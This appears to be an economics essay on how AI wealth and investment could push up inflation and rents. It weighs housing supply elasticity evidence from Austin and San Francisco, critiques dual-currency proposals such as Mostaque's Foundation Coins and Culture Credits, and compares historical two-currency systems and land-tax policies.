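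Between July and 23 November, Williams raised his forecast for inflation at the end of the year from about 3.25% to about 3.5% (Sahm, *Work to Do*, 2026). He still expected it to slow to just above 2% in 2027 as tariffs faded, energy prices normalised and the supply of AI goods caught up with demand. Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, was more worried. He argued that the AI boom could overheat the economy and was indirectly raising the price of services (CBS News, *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*, 2026).

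The economy could overheat even if AI disappoints. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan of the St. Louis Fed argue that people who expect AI to make them richer spend more now, and firms invest more, before any rise in productivity (described in Angelo (2026), *'Inflationary surge'*). If productivity then rises, supply catches up and inflation falls. If it doesn't, the economy could face weak growth and high inflation together. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan did not estimate the size of the effect. Aldasoro and colleagues also expect AI to raise inflation before lowering it, and describe the effect so far as modest.

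For people who need a home, the Fed's response may matter more than the price of chips. Duprey (2026) reports in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat* that the Fed's main interest rate stood at 3.75% to 4% in late November, a quarter of a point higher than in June, and that markets expected another quarter-point rise on 9 December. If mortgage rates also rise by a quarter of a point, a buyer who borrows $300,000 pays about $62 a month more in interest, six times the extra cost of electricity in the Texas forecast. Only part of this increase is due to AI, since the Fed is also reacting to oil and tariffs, and nobody can say how large that part is.

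### Why some of these prices should fall again

When producers can make more of a good, a high price attracts new supply until the price falls back towards the cost of making more. Suppose a new gas plant covers all its costs, including a normal profit, if it sells power at 6 cents per kWh. Demand jumps and the price rises to 9 cents. Investors build plants until the price is close to 6 cents again. If the wait for turbines raises the cost of a new plant to 7 cents per kWh, the price settles at 7 cents until turbine makers expand too.

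Memory chips have gone through this cycle several times. A standard 8-gigabit chip sold for about $8 in September 2018 and for less than $3 a year later. The price climbed to about $4 in 2021, then dropped to about $1.30 in 2023, when the big memory makers were losing money. A factory takes two or three years to build, so manufacturers who respond to the same high price tend to finish their new factories at about the same time, often after demand has weakened. Anyone who can put off buying a laptop has a good chance of paying less later.

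This time, demand may exceed what factories can produce for longer. The BIS bulletin cites industry forecasts that global AI investment will grow 55% to 70% a year, from $500 billion now to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030. People who sell AI equipment have an interest in such forecasts. If the forecasts are right, chips could stay expensive for years. If they are too high, chipmakers will have built too much capacity and prices could fall very fast.

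The supply of some inputs responds to demand much more slowly than the supply of chips. It takes about four or five years to train an electrician. Copper mines take longer to open than factories, and the next mine often has poorer ore than the last, so the price may settle above its old level even after supply has caught up. Power lines need permission from everyone along the route. The prices of all these inputs can still fall, given enough time.

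The supply of land in a particular place can't grow the way the supply of chips can. AI companies have little reason to want city sites, but their spending can still delay construction that would make better use of them. If a developer postpones a block of flats in 2026 because the electricians are working at a data centre or the loan costs too much, tenants have to compete for the existing homes until someone builds it, even if chip prices have fallen in the meantime.

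## How far the supply of land and housing can respond

The rent of 57 in the example of the 100 households depends on the supply staying fixed at 100 units. With 190 units, the same 5,700 of spending would bring the rent back to 30. The ten rich households would take up all the extra space, and each of the ninety poorer households would keep a whole unit, so the new homes would protect the poorer households even though none of them moved in.

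Hardly any city builds that much quickly. Austin, Texas, added 30% to its housing stock between 2015 and 2024, compared with 9% nationally, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Austin’s Surge of New Housing Construction Drove Down Rents* (2026). Going from 100 units to 190 would take more than 20 years at Austin's pace and about 70 at the national pace.

Higher rents alone would not get a city there either. If each extra home costs more to build than the last, builders stop adding homes while rents are still above 30. Builders would need cheaper construction or looser rules to add more.

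### What holds builders back

Water and steep slopes rule out building on a lot of land. *The Geographic Determinants of Housing Supply* (Saiz, 2010) used satellite data to measure how much of the area within 50 km of each American city's centre is sea, lake, wetland or a slope steeper than 15%. Builders cannot use 73% of that area around San Francisco, compared with 4% around Austin. In Los Angeles, districts made up mostly of steep slopes covered 48% of the area but held less than 4% of the people, even though homes there were among the most expensive in the country.

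Zoning limits what owners may build on the remaining land. Until 2024, Austin restricted the height of buildings within 540 feet of a single-family house, an area of about 21 acres around each one. The city cut the distance to 75 feet, which reduced the area to less than half an acre. It also reduced the minimum lot size from 5,750 square feet to 1,800, so the land once required for one house is now enough for three.

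Other rules make each home more expensive. Austin used to require parking spaces with nearly every new building, and two staircases in some blocks of flats that now need only one. Approval and construction also take time.

### Saiz's estimates

Saiz estimated each metropolitan area's supply elasticity from the land measure, an index of local building rules, and changes in prices and the number of homes between 1970 and 2000. The population-weighted average was 1.75. San Francisco's elasticity was 0.66 and Austin's was 3.00.

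The table puts these numbers into the 100-household example. Saiz worked with house prices, so applying the estimates to rents is an approximation.

| How builders respond | Supply elasticity | Units | Rent per unit | Space for each of the ninety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can add homes | 0 | 100 | 57 | 0.53 |
| As in San Francisco | 0.66 | 129 | 44 | 0.68 |
| As in the average metropolitan area | 1.75 | 150 | 38 | 0.79 |
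| As in Austin | 3.00 | 162 | 35 | 0.85 |

Even in San Francisco, the housing supply is not completely fixed over several decades. But the ninety would lose about a third of their space there, twice as much as in Austin.

Saiz's equation also suggests why. It adds a number for geography to a number for regulation, and the elasticity is one divided by the total. The two numbers are about 1.14 and 0.37 for San Francisco, which gives an elasticity of 0.66. They are about 0.05 and 0.28 for Austin. If San Francisco had Austin's number for regulation, its elasticity would rise only to about 0.70.

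This discouraging finding may understate what reformers could achieve, because the regulation scores come from a 2005 survey and the equation compares cities as they were. It cannot predict what would happen if San Francisco allowed blocks of flats on every street.

The estimates are also getting old. Phoenix had a near-average elasticity of 1.61, yet Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) found that it ranked ninth of 20 large areas for price growth between 2000 and 2024. In a conference draft of the same paper, they found that building there had slowed so much that Phoenix no longer looked much different from Los Angeles. Baum-Snow and Duranton (2025), in *Housing Supply and Housing Affordability*, also conclude that supply limits seem to be tightening.

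### The challenge to the standard view

Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, tested whether cities differ as much as Saiz's elasticities imply. If total income grows by 10% in both San Francisco and Austin, and people spend a constant share of it on housing, those elasticities imply about 6% higher prices and 4% more homes in San Francisco, and 2.5% higher prices and 7.5% more homes in Austin.

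A comparison of American metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2020 found that prices and the number of homes both grew faster where income grew faster, and that these increases were the same in cities with supposedly elastic and inelastic housing supply. The implied supply elasticity was about 1 in both groups. The result was the same with Saiz's estimates and three other measures of supply limits, with rents instead of prices, and with data going back to 1980. It also held for the extra demand that remote work created after 2019 alone.

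*Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) compares San Francisco with Houston. Between 2000 and 2020, house prices after inflation rose by 2.4% a year in San Francisco and 1% in Houston, while income per person rose by 2.2% and 0.83%. Prices grew slightly faster than incomes in both cities, and San Francisco's prices rose more than Houston's mainly because its residents' incomes did.

Michael Wiebe objected, in a comment reprinted by Econlib, that a city's building limits also determine how many people can move there. A city that blocks new homes will have fewer newcomers and less total income, so total income is a poor measure of demand. The economist Scott Sumner compared using this measure to explaining Europe's low petrol use by its small cars, when Europeans buy small cars partly because petrol taxes are high.

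Louie and colleagues reasonably reply that even if building limits keep newcomers out, the remaining demand still raises prices and leads to some building. The ratio of housing growth to price growth therefore still gives the supply elasticity. They also got the same results when they looked at income per person and population separately.

Another critic, Salim Furth, noticed that at the same rate of income growth, prices rose faster in cities with tighter limits on housing supply. Louie and colleagues think this reflects growing demand for attractive places, not a shortage of homes. The two explanations are difficult to separate because cities with tight limits also tend to be attractive. Saiz found that places hemmed in by water and hills also had higher incomes and more tourists.

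Neither side denies that new homes lower prices. Louie and colleagues expect prices to fall if, for example, a new technique makes construction much cheaper. But they doubt that the usual measures of zoning and land show where builders will respond most, so they also doubt that relaxing zoning rules would make housing much more affordable.

### What the dispute means for an AI boom

With an elasticity of 1, the rent in the 100-household example was 41. That is close to the 44 from Saiz's estimate for San Francisco, so tenants there would face a large increase whichever side is right. The dispute matters more for a city like Austin, where the rent would be 41 rather than the 35 from Saiz's estimate. Growing AI companies in places with room to build would leave tenants much better off if Saiz is right, but if Louie and colleagues are right, it would mostly shift the rent increases to those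 places.

Both estimates may overstate how far supply would respond to AI wealth, because they mix growth in income per person with growth in population. In *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets*, Louie, Mondragon and colleagues (2026) imagine a city where every household wins the lottery and nobody moves in. People bid for better homes and locations, so prices rise, but nobody needs another home. If many poor newcomers arrive instead, builders add a lot of cheap flats and prices hardly change. Data for 2000 to 2020 fit this account, since supply looks quite inelastic when income per person grows and much more elastic when population grows.

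AI wealth is closer to the lottery, and the paper gives the rising incomes of Bay Area technology workers as a possible real example. If only rich households win, more rich households move in, prices rise and poorer households leave. The number of occupied homes can fall. But if the winners spend enough on local services, the people who provide those services earn more, and some can afford to stay.

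### Austin after its boom

Austin attracted technology workers throughout the 2010s, and its rents rose by 93% between 2010 and 2019, more than in any other major American city. This happened even though the city had ample land and a high estimated elasticity of housing supply.

The new homes eventually lowered rents. According to Pew, the median rent fell from $1,546 in December 2021 to $1,296 in January 2026, or from 15% above the national median to 4% below it. Between 2023 and 2024, rents fell by 11.4% in older, cheaper large buildings but by only 2.6% in the newest ones. This is good evidence that expensive new flats help poorer tenants, because better-off people who move into them stop competing for the old ones.

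KEDT's *Austin rents dropped over 7% since last year* (2026) attributes the decline in rents both to new flats and to fewer people moving to the city. The Texas Tribune (2025) also reported that job and population growth slowed as building increased rapidly. The city's population still grew by 18,000 between 2022 and 2024.

Pew gives reform much of the credit for Austin's new homes, but the best-known reforms came after rents had peaked. The city abolished most parking requirements in 2023 and reduced its minimum lot size in 2024. An earlier reform, a 2007 zoning category for taller buildings, had led to about 17,600 homes, finished or under way, by early 2024, or at most 15% of the 120,000 homes the city added. Strong demand and plentiful land probably explain much of the rest.

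Low rents have since discouraged builders. GlobeSt (2026) reported that Austin had 16,595 flats under construction at the end of 2025, down from 26,990 a year earlier. Rents rose 1.3% in the second quarter of 2026, the first quarterly increase since 2022, according to CRE Daily's *Austin Multifamily Rents Rise as Supply Glut Starts to Ease*. That left the average rent only $120 a month higher than in 2019.

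Projects from the boom are still opening. Austin is on course to rank second among American cities for new flats completed in 2026, according to CultureMap Austin's *Austin leads as No. 2 for most new apartments built in 2026* (2026). In May, the city's median rent was still 5.6% lower than a year earlier, according to Apartment List's *Austin Rent Report* (2026).

### San Francisco's building record

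San Francisco, New York and Chicago "by and large" do not build housing, according to *Austin's Emerging Momentum is Driven by What Isn't Being Built* (Sen, 2026). Sen argues that this is why home values in New York and Chicago kept rising after 2022 despite high mortgage rates, and why San Francisco's market took off once AI money arrived.

In San Francisco, the lack of new homes mattered only once demand returned. Rents in Austin fell even though demand there stayed stronger than in most American cities.

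San Francisco could not simply copy Austin, because much of Austin's growth was suburban sprawl, which takes open land that the San Francisco area mostly lacks. Austin's suburbs added 214,000 homes in the same ten years, nearly twice as many as the city itself, and 77% of them were houses. The building inside Austin's city limits, where large blocks of flats made up almost half of the new homes, is more relevant to San Francisco.

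### Taller buildings and better transport

Building upwards adds homes without adding land. In a block of ten flats like the earlier one, each flat sells for $900,000, of which $550,000 is for the site, so the plot is worth $5.5 million. If the city allows only this owner to build 30 flats, the extra 20 hardly affect the price. If the taller building costs $450,000 per flat instead of $350,000, each flat leaves $450,000 for the site. The plot is then worth $13.5 million, and the owner keeps nearly all the benefit.

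If every owner gets the same permission, and enough of them build to bring the price of a flat down to $600,000, each plot is worth 30 × $150,000, or $4.5 million, which is less than before. Buyers pay a third less, even though the supply of land is unchanged. A city therefore helps tenants more by loosening the rules in many places than by making exceptions for a few plots.

Faster transport would bring more land within reach, as the optimists argue. Austin has about 3.6 times as much buildable land within 50 km of its centre as San Francisco does. To match Austin, San Francisco would have to draw commuters from up to 95 km away, assuming the buildable share of land is the same across that wider circle as within 50 km. Longer commutes would add to the housing supply only where the towns along the way allow new homes.

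### Status addresses

Some addresses may be what economists call positional goods, which appeal to buyers for the same reason as the one-of-a-kind art prints in Imas's experiment. As early as 1776, Adam Smith listed "mere vanity and fashion" among the reasons for high ground rents, in a passage quoted by Louie, Mondragon and colleagues.

Suppose 20 houses face a famous park. The city could replace them with towers and give 400 households the view, but it could not give all 400 one of the 20 best addresses in town. It can, however, put more flats within easy reach of a hospital by building another hospital or a faster bus route.

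If AI millionaires bid only against one another for the 20 houses, tenants elsewhere lose little, as in the example of the separate district. But tenants do lose if the new owners block flats nearby to keep the street exclusive, because this reduces the supply of ordinary homes.

### Whether AI can speed up permits

In 2025, Austin began testing an AI tool from Archistar that checks building plans and flags likely problems within one working day. Pew reports that the city expects the tool to halve total review time. Austin had already cut site plan review times by more than half between 2023 and 2024 by simplifying its rules and procedures.

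The saving would be useful but small. The builder in the earlier example would save 2.5% of the price of a home by getting approval six months sooner. As Kaufman pointed out, faster permits also don't change how many homes an owner may build. Neighbours could use similar software to write better objections.

There is no evidence yet that AI has changed how people vote on new housing, and past booms suggest that its effect could go either way. Saiz found that cities were more likely to adopt limits on growth when they were already expanding and their land was valuable, because homeowners had more to protect. AI wealth could therefore make San Francisco's rules stricter. In Austin, however, 71% of voters approved a $350 million bond for affordable housing in 2022, the year rents peaked, and the council passed its most far-reaching zoning changes over the next three years.

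## Separate currencies for physical and digital goods

Even cities that want more homes take years to build them, so some people would rather keep AI wealth out of the housing market. Emad Mostaque proposes two kinds of money, one for land, food and energy and another for software and other digital services. Supporters hope this would stop people who make fortunes in software from bidding up rents.

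### Mostaque's two versions

Mostaque's book *The Last Economy* (2025) assigns separate currencies to physical and digital goods. According to the book's glossary, Intelligent Internet's *A Lexicon of Intelligent Economics*, Foundation Coins are a finite currency for physical goods (the "Atomic Economy"), and Culture Credits are a plentiful currency for digital goods (the "Bit Economy"). People receive Culture Credits as an "Abundance Dividend".

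Mostaque's company, Intelligent Internet, had used the same names differently in a plan published a month earlier. The plan, *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper*, describes Culture Credits as currencies for countries and other jurisdictions. Each jurisdiction issues its own credits, backed by a reserve of Foundation Coins. If the reserve falls below a minimum, which Mostaque has yet to set, the jurisdiction must charge higher fees, borrow or issue fewer credits. Anyone can swap credits for coins through an automated market.

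The whitepaper's economic rules do not reserve either currency for particular goods, so a French person could presumably buy both bread and software with French credits. This system is closer to the gold standard, in which gold backed national banknotes, than to one with separate currencies for physical and digital goods.

In September 2025, Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution that the coin would be like gold. The other money would be like cash, and people would receive it for being human, but Mostaque called it "the part we haven't quite figured out yet".

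The rules for creating coins raise a problem for anyone who hopes they will protect tenants. Companies that run the network's computers would earn 50 coins for each block of transactions, and the reward would halve every 210,000 blocks. The total could therefore never exceed

50 × 210,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 21 million

and just over 99% of the coins would be in circulation about 12 years after the launch. To earn them, an operator would have to show that its computers had done useful work, such as training AI models or answering people's requests. The money for land and food would thus go first to people who own a lot of computing power, the group whose wealth worries tenants now.

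Mostaque wants each country's citizens to own these operators, which would spread the coins more widely. But shared ownership would protect tenants just as well if the operators earned dollars.

A fixed number of coins would also favour whoever got them early. If the physical economy grew by 3% a year and each coin changed hands as often as before, prices in coins would fall by about 3% a year. Someone who kept a coin for 24 years could buy about twice as much with it.

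The dividend of credits has the opposite weakness. The nurse in the earlier example spends $200 a month on digital services, and AI is already making those cheaper. If the credits could buy only digital services, the nurse would have no use for more than $200 worth a month. If the nurse could swap the rest for coins, the credits would help with the rent, but other people could also swap theirs and bid for the same flats.

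### A more detailed design

In *Designing the Dual Currency*, a group called Intelligent Economics works out in more detail how the split between physical and digital goods might operate. The example of the engineer who outbids a teacher comes from this design note. In *Resources & Downloads*, the group describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation and lists itself, rather than a person, as the author of its working paper.

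In the group's design, people can spend Foundation Coins on housing, food, energy and materials, but not on digital services. They earn Culture Credits by mentoring colleagues, writing open-source software or teaching a class, and spend them on services such as tutoring, design and concerts. Credits lose 8% to 15% of their value each year, which encourages people to spend them. Holders can convert credits into coins, but the group wants this to be slow or costly so that digital wealth does not flow straight into rents.

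These rules would pay some people in the wrong currency. The group wants to protect the teacher, but it counts education as part of the digital economy, so the teacher could be paid for a class in credits, which shrink every year and cannot pay the rent. An Nvidia employee who sells AI chips, which are physical goods, would earn coins. The group acknowledges that the boundary is blurry and does not know, for example, whether a plumber who trains an apprentice should receive coins, credits or both.

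### Free exchange

Suppose that the ten rich households in the 100-household example receive their extra 900 each in credits, and that landlords accept only coins. If anyone can swap one credit for one coin, each rich household swaps 270 credits and adds the coins to its housing budget. Total housing spending is 5,700 and the rent is 57, the same as with a single currency.

A floating exchange rate would lower the rent only temporarily. If a credit fell to half a coin, the ten could add only 135 coins each, and the rent would be 43.5. But an employer who wanted to keep an engineer would then have to pay 1,800 credits to match a rival's offer of 900 coins. Once salaries had adjusted, the rent would be 57 again.

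Much AI wealth would probably never take the form of credits. Nvidia, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix sell chips, so their customers would pay them in coins. Anthropic's staff hold shares, and a government would have to decide whether a share counts as physical or digital. If it called shares digital, a pension fund that sold some would have to convert the proceeds before using them to pay for anyone's heating.

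AI companies would also need coins, because they sell digital services but buy chips, electricity and buildings. A ban on conversion would stop them from paying their electricity bills. To let the industry operate, the government would have to allow companies to convert very large sums from one currency to the other, and officials would have to distinguish a company's spending on power from its staff's spending on houses.

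### Fees and limits

A conversion fee reduces what the rich can bid. Suppose the ten households set aside 30% of their credits for housing, whatever the fee.

| Fee for changing credits into coins | Rent per unit | Space for each of the ninety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 0.53 |
| 3% | 56 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 52 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 44 | 0.69 |
| Nobody may convert | 30 | 1.00 |

A conversion fee has to be very high to make much difference, and at that level it works like a tax on everyone with a digital job. A freelance translator who earns 100 credits a month and faces a 50% fee can buy only 50 coins' worth of food and housing. A government could target high earners more precisely with an ordinary income tax.

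The last row works only because the ten also earn 100 coins each. People whose whole salary came in credits could not buy food, so the government would have to let everyone convert a limited number of credits into coins. People who wanted to convert more would look for ways around the limit.

Suppose each person may exchange up to 2,000 credits a month for coins at one to one, and an engineer has reached the limit. A nurse needs 200 credits for digital services and could get them officially for 200 coins. The engineer offers 260 credits for the same 200 coins. The nurse accepts, pays for the services and has 60 credits left over. A coin now costs 1.3 credits on an unofficial market, and the engineer has 200 more coins to bid for housing.

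A landlord could also help the engineer by charging the normal rent in coins but choosing the tenant who pays 1,000 credits a month for a "building app". Inspectors would have to judge whether the app was worth that many credits.

Credits would lose value each year, which would make the limit harder to enforce. Someone who saved 50,000 credits for a deposit and lost 10% a year would have about 29,500 after five years. Savers would therefore try to quickly exchange their credits for something that keeps its value, such as coins or land. Intelligent Economics predicts this selling pressure and calls the exchange between the two currencies the hardest unsolved problem in its design.

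For a first trial, the group prefers an exchange rate that can move between 5 and 20 credits to the coin. If the rate reached either end, officials would suspend conversion until a council met. During a suspension, people who urgently needed coins for rent or food could get them only on the unofficial market.

### Money for approved purposes

The psychiatrist and economist Stefan Brunnhuber wants to restrict money for a different reason. Under his plan, described in The Seneca Effect's blog post *Changing the Money System. Changing Everything*, central banks would issue a digital currency that could pay only for projects, such as hospitals and renewable energy, that serve the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The post suggests that workers on these projects would receive most of their wages in ordinary money, since the new currency could not buy groceries.

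Those goals include affordable housing, so Brunnhuber's currency could pay for new flats. But the builders would still have to bid against everyone else for sites, electricians and transformers.

The blog compares the plan to American food stamps, which people can spend only on food. Food stamps also show how people can legally get around such a restriction. A family that spends $600 a month on food and receives $300 in stamps can use the stamps for half of its food and put the $300 it saves towards rent.

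Suppose an engineer earns 10,000 a month, spends 1,000 of it on digital services, and starts receiving 1,000 of the salary in digital credits that nobody can convert into ordinary money. The engineer can pay for the services with the credits and still bid as much as before for a flat. Only credits beyond the engineer's usual digital spending would reduce the bid.

### Points that nobody can sell

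Access to housing stays equal only if each household has an allowance that it cannot sell, which is rationing. Song compares rationing with a market in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*. A government hands out points that can buy only the scarce good, such as living space. People cannot use the points for anything else, so they spend them all, and a household's space is

space = its points ÷ everyone's points × total space

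Money does not appear in the formula. If the 100 households receive equal points, each gets one of the 100 units, even if ten of them earn ten times as much as the rest.

The drawback is that people need different amounts of space. Suppose a large family and a single person share four units of space, and the family values space three times as much. In Song's model, the best division gives three units to the family and one to the single person, but equal points give them two each. By Song's formula, this is as bad as losing about 12% of the space and dividing the rest in the best way. The government could give the family more points, but then everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

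Song also simulated 500 households with different needs. A market worked better than equal points only when households with more purchasing power tended to own less of the scarce good, with a correlation between the two below about −0.36. In real cities, rich people usually own more property, which would favour points. But Song invented the households' preferences, and the result could change if their needs differed more.

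Letting people sell their allowances changes the outcome. Suppose each of the 100 households gets a permit to rent one unit at the old rent of 30. If households may sell permits, the price r settles where total spending on rent and permits equals 30% of everyone's income, including the value of their permits:

100 × (30 + r) = 0.3 × (19,000 + 100r), so r is about 39.

| | Space for each of the ninety | Space for each of the ten | Money each of the ninety has left |
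|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 0.53 | 5.26 | 70 |
| Permits that nobody may sell | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70 |
| Permits that households may sell | 0.61 | 4.54 | 97 |

When households can sell permits, the ninety end up with much less space than under strict rationing. But they sell by choice, so they must prefer the extra money. A government might still forbid sales to let nurses and teachers live near their work, or to keep people in debt from giving up their homes.

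In both cases, landlords pay for the protection by losing the 2,700 in extra rent that the boom would have brought them. Song avoids this difficulty by assuming that the scarce good is public. A city where most homes are private would have to control rents, buy the homes or compensate the owners, and also watch for illegal subletting. The points would work the same way whether people earned dollars, coins or credits, so a city that rationed housing would not need two currencies. A city could also limit who can bid by reserving some homes for residents, which would not require changing the money either.

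### A currency for AI agents

Some researchers have proposed separate money for AI agents, but their aim is to prevent financial crises. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to trade with one another faster than people can follow. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in American share prices that automated trading is thought to have caused. If agents used their own currency, a crash among them might do less damage to the ordinary economy.

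Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that people could exchange the currencies under some human supervision. They think "a fully impermeable sandbox", with the two economies cut off from each other, "would be useless" because agents would still have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money.

The economist Markus Brunnermeier has a similar aim for financial markets. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he proposes separate trading venues for slow, simple orders and for fast orders from AI. If the AI venue failed, people could keep trading in the other one.

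A barrier between the two currencies that holds for a few hours or days could be enough to contain a crash. It would do little to hold down rents, because the owner of a successful AI agent could gradually convert a year's profits into the physical currency and then buy a house. To protect tenants, a government would have to limit the total amount that people convert over many years, which is much harder.

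### Four countries with two kinds of money

Several governments have run two kinds of money side by side, mainly to obtain foreign currency or to stop it from leaving. Their experience shows who ends up with the better money and how well the barrier between the two holds, though none of them was testing whether a second currency protects tenants from rich bidders.

| Country and currencies | Years | Exchange rate | Who gained most |
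|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba: ordinary and convertible pesos | 1994–2021 | 1 to 1 for state companies, about 24 to 1 for households | People with tourist tips or relatives abroad, and state importers |
| China: yuan and foreign exchange certificates | 1980–1994 | Officially equal, but certificates cost more on the street | People who dealt with foreigners, and street money changers |
| East Germany: East and West German marks | 1974–1990 | Officially equal, but several East German marks to one West German mark on the street | Families with relatives in the West, and the state |
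| South Africa: commercial and financial rand | 1979–1983 and 1985–1995 | Financial rand often 20% to 40% cheaper | Foreign investors |

The Seneca Effect also cites imperial China, where people used copper coins for everyday purchases and silver ingots for taxes and large payments. But as the blog notes, the state did not forbid anyone to buy a particular good with either metal, so this is a poor precedent for a currency that people could not legally use to buy housing.

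#### Cuba

Cuba introduced the convertible peso after the collapse of the Soviet Union cut off much of its trade and aid. The government wanted the dollars that tourists and emigrants were bringing in, so it sold imported food, soap and clothes for convertible pesos, each worth about a dollar.

In the late 2010s, a Cuban state employee earned about 800 ordinary pesos a month, worth roughly 33 convertible pesos. A waiter who received five convertible pesos a day in tips made more than that in a week. This gave doctors and engineers a reason to leave their jobs for tourism, much as Baumol expected workers to follow higher pay.

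Rice, beans and other staples were very cheap in ordinary pesos because of state price controls and the ration book, which dates from 1962, not because of the second currency. The ration did not last the month, and people bought anything extra at farmers' markets or convertible-peso shops, where prices were in line with the 24-to-1 rate. A litre of cooking oil at two convertible pesos cost a state employee 48 ordinary pesos, or 6% of a month's pay.

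The law's effect is even clearer in housing. Cubans could not legally buy and sell homes until 2011, so tourist money could do little to push up prices. Once sales became legal, sellers often asked for convertible pesos, which favoured buyers with family abroad.

On 1 January 2021, Cuba's government set a single rate of 24 pesos to the dollar and began to withdraw the convertible peso. State importers, which had been getting a dollar for one peso, now had to pay 24. The government also raised the minimum monthly wage from 400 pesos to 2,100. Official consumer prices rose by 77% that year, and many economists thought the true increase was much larger. By the end of 2022, a dollar cost more than 150 pesos on the informal market. At that rate the new minimum wage was worth less than $14, compared with about $17 for the old one at 24 pesos to the dollar.

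Several other things could have raised prices around the time of the merger, so the inflation that followed is weak evidence that having two pesos had held prices down for a quarter of a century. The pandemic had stopped tourism, the economy had shrunk by about 11% in 2020, the United States had tightened its sanctions, and the government was creating money to cover its deficit. The merger also exposed a subsidy that the 1-to-1 rate had hidden in the accounts of state importers. It did not end the divide between people with and without foreign money, because the government had already opened shops that accepted only foreign-currency bank balances.

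#### China

From April 1980, foreigners in China had to change their money into foreign exchange certificates, which they used in hotels and in "Friendship Stores", which sold imported and scarce goods. A certificate officially had the same value as ordinary yuan, but street changers paid more because many Chinese people wanted the goods. By some accounts, they paid at least 50% more than face value in some years. The extra money went to people who could get certificates from foreigners, such as taxi drivers and hotel staff.

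The certificates did not prevent inflation. Consumer prices rose by more than 18% in 1988, while the system was in full use, because the government was lifting price controls and credit was growing fast. City dwellers had cheap housing because employers allocated most flats at token rents, not because of the certificates. Many people also needed coupons to buy grain until the early 1990s.

China stopped issuing certificates at the start of 1994 and moved the official exchange rate from 5.8 to 8.7 yuan to the dollar. Inflation reached 24% that year, but it had already climbed to about 15% in 1993, and companies had been trading much of their foreign currency at close to the new rate. Ending the certificates therefore probably caused little of the inflation.

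#### East Germany

East Germany's state-run Intershops sold coffee, chocolate, jeans and electronics for Western money. Citizens could legally hold West German marks from 1974, but from 1979 they had to exchange the marks for special cheques before shopping there. The shops brought the state foreign currency and let families with relatives in the West buy goods that their neighbours could not.

Rents in East Germany were extremely low because the government had frozen them at close to their 1930s level, not because of the Intershops. The government also allocated flats itself, and hundreds of thousands of households were waiting for one in the 1980s. Many old buildings were falling apart because rents did not cover repairs. Comparing rents alone would make East Germany look like a success for tenants, because it would leave out the wait for flats.

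Western money could shorten some of those waits. Through a state company called Genex, West Germans could pay for gifts to relatives in the East, including cars and prefabricated houses. The government thus let people with access to Western money bypass its own allocation system. A government with separate coins and credits would be tempted to do the same if owners of AI companies offered it enough credits for a few good plots of land.

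#### South Africa

South Africa's financial rand separated two groups of users more successfully. A foreigner who sold South African shares received financial rand, which only another foreign investor could buy. The sale therefore did not use up the country's dollars or push down the commercial rand that importers used. Officials could enforce these rules more easily than rules about what every household may buy, because they applied mainly to foreign investors who dealt through banks.

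The financial rand let foreign investors buy assets at a discount. If it cost 30% less than the commercial rand, a foreigner could buy shares worth 100 rand for 70 commercial rand. The dividends were paid in commercial rand, so a 10% dividend became a return of about 14%. A foreigner who could buy a house with financial rand would have had the same advantage over local buyers.

People could also profit from the gap by moving money across the barrier. They could buy financial rand cheaply abroad, bring them in as an investment, and then use a false import bill to take the money out at the commercial rate. At a 30% discount, each round trip turned 70 dollars into 100.

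The financial rand may have slowed the rise in import prices after foreign investors fled in 1985, but consumer prices still rose by more than 10% every year from 1985 to 1992. South Africa also faced sanctions in those years and restricted how much money its residents could take abroad, so the effect of the financial rand is hard to isolate. When the government abolished it in March 1995, its discount to the commercial rand had already narrowed, and the single rand hardly moved.

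### What a pilot could test

Intelligent Economics admits that nobody has tested whether separate currencies hold down the prices of physical goods. Its examples are mostly local currencies, which aim to keep money circulating among nearby businesses. About 3,000 consumers and 600 businesses use one of them, the Chiemgauer in Bavaria. People buy it with euros and can change it back for a 5% charge that goes to local charities. Only about 600,000 Chiemgauer are in circulation, far too few to affect Bavarian rents.

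Intelligent Economics' *Build the Next World* also describes the group's plan for its own trial, in which about 500 people would use the two currencies for six months and outside auditors would check the results. In the simplest version, people would buy coins at a one-to-one rate with their country's ordinary money and could change them back for a 3% fee.

This trial could show whether people like using credits, but not whether the system lowers rents. Landlords would still accept dollars, so an engineer with a dollar salary could outbid a teacher without using any credits. Five hundred participants are also too few to change a city's rents, and most leases would outlast the six-month trial.

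The trial's design also conflicts with the group's legal plan, which is to avoid financial regulation by treating credits as loyalty points that nobody can turn into ordinary money. In the trial, people could turn credits into dollars by first changing them into coins.

A laboratory experiment could test the claim about prices more cheaply. Researchers could give volunteers unequal incomes and let them bid for a fixed number of homes. Some groups would use one currency, and others would use two, with free exchange, an exchange fee or a ban on exchange. If the ban lowered home prices, the researchers could then allow private deals and see how long the lower prices lasted.

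## Land taxes, public funds, transfers and reserved housing

Governments can protect tenants from the effects of AI wealth without a second currency. They can tax land or capital, save the income from a boom in a public fund, pay cash to households, or reserve some homes for local people. The effect on tenants depends on whether a policy adds homes, moves some of the gains to people who missed out, or only changes who gets existing homes.

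The table applies some of these policies to the 100 households. Ten households earn 1,000 and the other ninety earn 100. Each tax raises 2,000 a year.

| Policy | Rent per unit | Space for each of the ninety | Money each of the ninety has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 0.53 | 70 |
| A tax of 200 on each rich household, shared equally among all 100 | 57 | 0.63 | 84 |
| A land tax of 20 per unit, shared equally among all 100 | 63 | 0.57 | 84 |
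| A land tax of 20 per unit, spent on 33 new homes | 43 | 0.70 | 70 |
| 90 units reserved for the ninety | 30 (300 for the other ten) | 1.00 | 70 |

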